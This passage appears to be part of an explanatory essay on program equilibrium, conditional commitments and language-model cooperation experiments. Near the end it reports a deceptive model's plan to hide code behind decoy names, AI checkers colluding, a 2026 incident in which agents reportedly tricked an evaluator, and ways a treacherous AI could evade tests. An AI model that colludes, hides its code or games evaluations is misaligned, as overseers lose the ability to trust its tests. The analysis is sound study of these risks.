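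The assumption about punishment matters because a fallback can encourage aggressive demands. A player who knows that failed bargaining leads to slot 3 rather than no meeting has less reason to give way. DiGiovanni suggests that players might agree to an improvement only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been without it. To check this, they have to work out what the other program would have done in a situation that never arises. The proofs also assume that players choose their programs independently, but in a commitment race one player may choose first. DiGiovanni says that one of the algorithms in the earlier paper needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

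### Revealing information only to those who won't abuse it

Even without threats, bargaining can fail because the players have private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) adapt an example in which one country offers another a share of some territory without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. If the second country refuses, they go to war.

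Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the second country would win 80 per cent of the time if it is strong and 40 per cent if it is weak. It then expects 0.7 from war if strong and 0.3 if weak, and will accept no less. Suppose also that the first country thinks there is a one in four chance that the second is strong. It can offer 0.7 and keep 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3 instead, it keeps 0.7 when the second country is weak and expects 0.1 from war when it is strong, for an average of 0.55. The first country therefore makes the lower offer, which leads to war if the second is strong.

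A strong country could avoid the war by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover where its defences are weak. The first country could then attack the weak point, and the strong country would lose, say, 0.2. Without inspections, the first country won't attack the weak point, because it could be in either of two equally likely locations and the first country would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country expects 0.7 from war and only 0.5 if it proves its strength and then suffers the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out.

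Conditional disclosure lets the second country admit the inspectors only if the first country's program commits it to making a fair offer and not attacking. They might agree that the second country gets 0.75 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong second country then gains 0.05, a weak one loses nothing, and the first country's average rises from 0.55 to about 0.59.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. Any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player, knowing only their own private information, expects at least as much as the others could hold them to. These include efficient outcomes where a player would gain by lying about their strength, because the disclosure is verifiable. Players who follow the agreement share their information with each other but not with anyone who deviates. Peters and Szentes's contracts disclose information unconditionally,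 so a player who has to punish a deviator can be exploited.

The theorem requires that players be able to check each other's private information, and it also allows extortion. The first country can threaten to go to war and attack one of the two locations at random. It would hit the vulnerable point half the time, so a strong opponent would expect 0.6 from war instead of 0.7. Some equilibria therefore give the strong country as little as 0.6 of the territory, even though a random attack would hurt the first country too.

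## Do the results hold when prediction is imperfect, as with language models?

Most of the results so far assume that players read each other's programs without error. In practice, a player may get only a hint of what the other will do, or may misread the other's code. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can survive some inaccuracy, because a player can be deterred from defecting by believing that discovery is likely enough.

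### How likely discovery has to be

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *translucent players* leak some information about their decisions. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting believes the other may notice and respond. Valerio Capraro and Halpern later used this idea to explain why people often cooperate in one-off experiments where defecting would pay more.

Suppose Alice and Bob both plan to cooperate. If Alice switches to defecting, Bob notices with probability d and defects too. Her expected payoff from defecting is then 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d, compared with 3 for cooperating, so she should cooperate if d is at least ½. If Bob notices 60 per cent of the time, she expects 2.6 from defecting.

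Discovery has to be more likely if Alice isn't sure of Bob's plans. Let β be the probability that he plans to cooperate. Cooperating then brings her 3β, and defecting brings her β(5 − 4d) + (1 − β). Cooperating is at least as good when

d ≥ (1 + β)/(4β).

This is about 56 per cent if β is 0.8 and 75 per cent if β is 0.5. If β is below 1/3, she should defect even if Bob is certain to notice.

Bob might also raise false alarms. Suppose again that he plans to cooperate, but mistakes Alice's cooperation for defection with probability e. Her expected payoff from cooperating is then 3(1 − e), so cooperating is worthwhile when 4d − 3e is at least 2. If Bob reads both actions correctly with the same probability q, then q must be at least 5/7. The same figure came up when Lewis's prisoners treated their own choices as evidence about each other. But here Alice's choice affects what Bob does, so a causal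 decision theorist can accept the argument too.

Both players have to be translucent. If only Alice is, Bob can defect without risk of discovery, so he defects regardless of what he sees. The argument also relies on Bob wanting to defect once he notices that Alice has. In Chicken, the more aggressive driver would instead benefit from being discovered.

### Seeing only how alike the programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied players who learn even less. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program in these games receives a single number measuring its similarity to its opponent, and uses that number to set its probability of cooperating.

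CliqueBot is an extreme case because it cooperates only if the two programs are identical. Making it less fragile by simply tolerating small differences invites exploitation. Suppose each player picks a tolerance between 0 and 1, the difference between two programs is the gap between their tolerances, and a program cooperates if the gap is no larger than its own tolerance. Two programs with a tolerance of 0.5 cooperate. But if one player switches to 0.2, the gap becomes 0.3, which exceeds her program's tolerance but not her opponent's. Her program defects, the other cooperates, and she gets 5. Any tolerance above zero can be exploited in a similar way.

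Noise in the measurement can help. Suppose each program's measurement is the gap plus an independent random error, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two programs with the same tolerance t then each cooperate with probability t. If one player lowers her tolerance by a small amount x, the probability that her program cooperates falls by 2x, because its tolerance is lower and the gap is larger. The probability that her opponent's program cooperates falls by x.

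If her program cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, she expects 1 − p + 4q − pq. If she lowers her tolerance, she gains about 2x(1 + t) from her own defections and loses about x(4 − t) from her opponent's. The net gain is x(3t − 2), which is positive only if t is above 2/3. Raising her tolerance doesn't help her either, because it makes her opponent cooperate less. Among programs of this kind, any shared tolerance up to 2/3 is therefore an equilibrium, and at 2/3 each player expects about 2.56. The noise helps because cooperation now declines gradually as the programs diverge, so even a small deviation makes the opponent cooperate less.

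Real programs differ in more ways than one number can capture, and a useful measure of similarity has to pick out the differences that matter. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let a language model (a neural network that produces text, including code) choose the measure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the opponent's code with their own and cooperate if the two are similar enough. The model wrote ten pairs of these programs without coordination, and each pair played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round.

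It is hard to tell how much of this was due to similarity, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using something like tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over 20 rounds without reading any code. The programs also never played against an opponent that imitated their code to exploit them.

### A blurred view of the opponent

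Duclaux and colleagues tested more systematically how cooperation depends on what programs know about each other. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Players choose from a library of eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and the other four run their opponent against simple test programs:

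- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.

Each program receives a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing, instead of its opponent's code. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its *caution*. If a program has no information about its opponent, each of the eight has a probability of 12.5 per cent. DUPOC would cooperate with three of them (CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and a copy of itself), which total 37.5 per cent, so it defects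 if its caution is 50 per cent.

The researchers generated the lists so that programs more similar to the real opponent get higher probabilities. They measured similarity in two ways, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently and by comparing the structure of their code. *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the list removes on average. Eight equally likely programs represent three bits of uncertainty, so at a transparency of 0.5 a draw removes one and a half bits on average.

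To find out which programs would spread, the researchers simulated *replicator dynamics*, starting from random mixtures of the eight programs. This model pairs the members of a large population at random. A program's share x changes at the rate x(f − m), where f is the program's expected payoff and m is the population's average payoff, so the share grows when the program earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

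Full cooperation became an equilibrium at a critical level of transparency, which rose with caution:

| Caution | Critical transparency, lists based on behaviour | Critical transparency, lists based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At or above this level, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of transparency. In those ranges they kept cycling, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches. The change was abrupt. For example, with behaviour-based lists and a caution of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

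The critical levels depend on the caution rule as well as on the information, so I don't think they show how much information cooperation needs in general. In both kinds of list, the real opponent always has the highest probability when transparency is above zero, because it matches itself more closely than any other program does. A program that acted on its best guess would therefore never misidentify its opponent, but none of the eight does this.

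The results also depend on the library of programs, which Duclaux and colleagues varied only with full transparency. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation with the original eight programs, and did so again when CUPOD was removed. When they added two "troll" programs, one that defects only against DUPOC and one that defects only against CUPOD, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. The first troll cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over DUPOC. Adding two more programs that search for proofs brought the share back to 100 per cent.

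All of these libraries contain DUPOC, and in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the original library, both players use it at least a ninth of the time. The experiments therefore don't show whether a population without such a program would cooperate. The table also assumes an answer to the unsolved question of how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single critical level of transparency.

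Duclaux and colleagues don't necessarily welcome this cooperation, because some proposals for making AI safe rely on AI systems to check each other's work. Mutual cooperation in the model represents collusion between those systems. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers could make collusion harder by limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

### Language models that read and write programs

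Language models can read code without proving anything about it, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested models on 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking them to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced every name in the code. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code.

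Programs that randomise were harder to predict, partly because even someone who understands such a program perfectly has to guess what it will do. For example, a program that defects 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting.

An accuracy of 88 per cent is well above the 5/7, or 71 per cent, that translucent players need, but it is an average over programs that nobody wrote to mislead a language model. An opponent can search for programs that the model misreads, and needs only one to exploit it. Newer models presumably read code better than those of 2025, but they can also write more misleading code.

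In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both sides of a game. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing its next program, the model saw the results so far and its opponent's previous code. The programs could also read each other's current code during play.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The model had one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped.

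All three kinds of player generally did best against a cooperative one. The deceptive and purely score-maximising players moderately exploited cooperative players, but the deceptive ones didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Replicator dynamics based on the payoffs led to a population of pure score-maximisers in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable.

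Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether the programs used their opponent's code by tracing where that text went inside each program. Use of the code was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply. The model was still adapting to its opponent between stages: another language model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves came to rely on the history of moves, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat.

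This makes the experiment weak evidence for program equilibrium. A program that reacts only to past moves is playing an ordinary repeated game, in which players can cooperate without reading each other's code. A single round has no past moves to react to. Adrian Hutter had earlier tested this case in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), using simpler learning programs that could predict each other. When the programs also took account of how their opponent was learning, they reliably learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they had much more trouble reaching a good outcome in Chicken.

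One deceptive player in the Coin Game did write a simulator. For each possible move, its program used a copy of the opponent's rule to work out the reply, then it chose the move with the best immediate result. The player's written plan was to hide the simulator behind harmless-looking names and a decoy function, but the finished code left out the decoy. The opponent was easy to simulate because its previous program followed a fixed rule.

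*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to respond to an opponent's code. The model (o4-mini again) writes a program, tests it against the opponent's, and revises it using the errors and scores. Then the other side does the same. In three simple games where both players always get the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these games, the best combination gives each player 11, but a mismatch can give each player −30. In a harder game, where two agents have to collect food together on a grid, the results fluctuated and got worse towards the end.

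No player in these games has a reason to defect, so the games test whether a model can coordinate with code it has read, not whether it can trust that code. I doubt the method would produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the opponent's code when it writes a program, but the finished program doesn't. The best response to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect, so both sides would soon be defecting.

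### Conditional commitments without prediction

Language models may cooperate more easily when someone else enforces the condition. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. All six always defected when they played a single round with no further help. The paper then compared four changes to the games: repeating them, giving players a reputation, offering a mediator, and allowing contracts. Mediators and contracts led to the most cooperation.

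A mediator chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, following a public plan that depends on who has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, like the flexible lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example.

Contracts make payments depend on what the players do. With the payoffs used here, a contract might require a lone defector to pay the other player 2.5, which would leave each with 2.5. Each player would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did, getting 3 rather than 2.5 if the other cooperated and 2.5 rather than 1 if the other defected.

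Neither arrangement requires the players to run each other's code or use it to predict each other, but both need a third party that everyone trusts to carry out the plan or collect the payments. Most of the models explained their choices at least partly in terms of self-interest. They also cooperated more when the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. So these models could identify the benefit of a conditional commitment when the game supplied one. Without a third party, the difficulty for two models is making such a commitment believable.

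### What simulating a real model requires

In these experiments, the models wrote short programs or chose actions themselves. Simulating a language model is a different task, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a few lines of code. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one neural network can't simply read another's weights. The first is that there are too many, and a network built to take them all as input would be larger and therefore harder for the other to read. The second is that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, since rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

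The alternative is to run the model, as Alice did with Bobble's AI. To learn what the real model will do, she needs the same weights and input. A model that manages money responds to its instructions, earlier messages, search results and market prices, and a single missing document could change its decision. If the input will include other players' actions, she has to predict those too, which can bring back the regress.

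Randomness is another obstacle. Language models usually choose each word by a random draw from probabilities that they calculate. Unless Alice also controls the draws, she has only mixed-strategy simulation, and even for that she has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. Trusting the AI stops being worthwhile for her if it steals at least 20 per cent of the time. An AI that stole that often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 14 runs without stealing, so 14 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that it steals less often. Fixing the random numbers doesn't always make the output repeatable, because computers that add numbers in a different order can round them differently, which can change one word and everything after it.

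Alice also needs to know that the model she tests is the one that will handle her money. Bobble could give her an honest model to test and deploy a different one, or add a secret instruction later. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would let her check that two files are the same, but she would still need evidence of which file Bobble's computers are running and what instructions it has been given.

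Even with the right model, a test is useless if the model can detect it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always find another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Otherwise, a player whose action wasn't a best response could switch to a program that looks the same but plays a best response. Her opponent would act as before, so she would gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

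They point out that testing a program without seeing inside it can have this flaw. If the tests cover only certain inputs, the program can behave well on those and badly on the rest. Tests can deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

An incident in 2026 shows that models sometimes act on the knowledge that they are being tested. During an evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that the agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told, or whether they would mistake real use for a test.

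How much it matters whether an AI can recognise tests depends on the stakes and the cost of testing. In Alice and Bobble's game (with payoffs in thousands of dollars), suppose a treacherous AI recognises each test with probability w, independently of the others. It behaves well in the tests it recognises, but steals in the others and in real use. If Alice always runs n tests and trusts the AI only if it passes them all, Bobble expects 150wⁿ from sending this AI and 25 from sending an honest one. He is better off sending the honest one only if wⁿ is below 1/6.

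If the AI recognises 95 per cent of tests, that takes 35 tests. At 7 each, they would cost 245, but Alice stands to gain only 25 from the deal. She can afford at most three, which are enough only if the AI recognises fewer than about 55 per cent of tests. Cheaper tests would help, unless they all have the same flaw, in which case an AI that recognises one would recognise them all.

Alice could make her tests more realistic by replaying records of real transactions. But the AI can wait for a situation that those records don't contain, such as the first time it has access to the whole account. It could also make a small payment and check whether the money arrives before stealing the rest, so a convincing test would have to imitate the bank as well.
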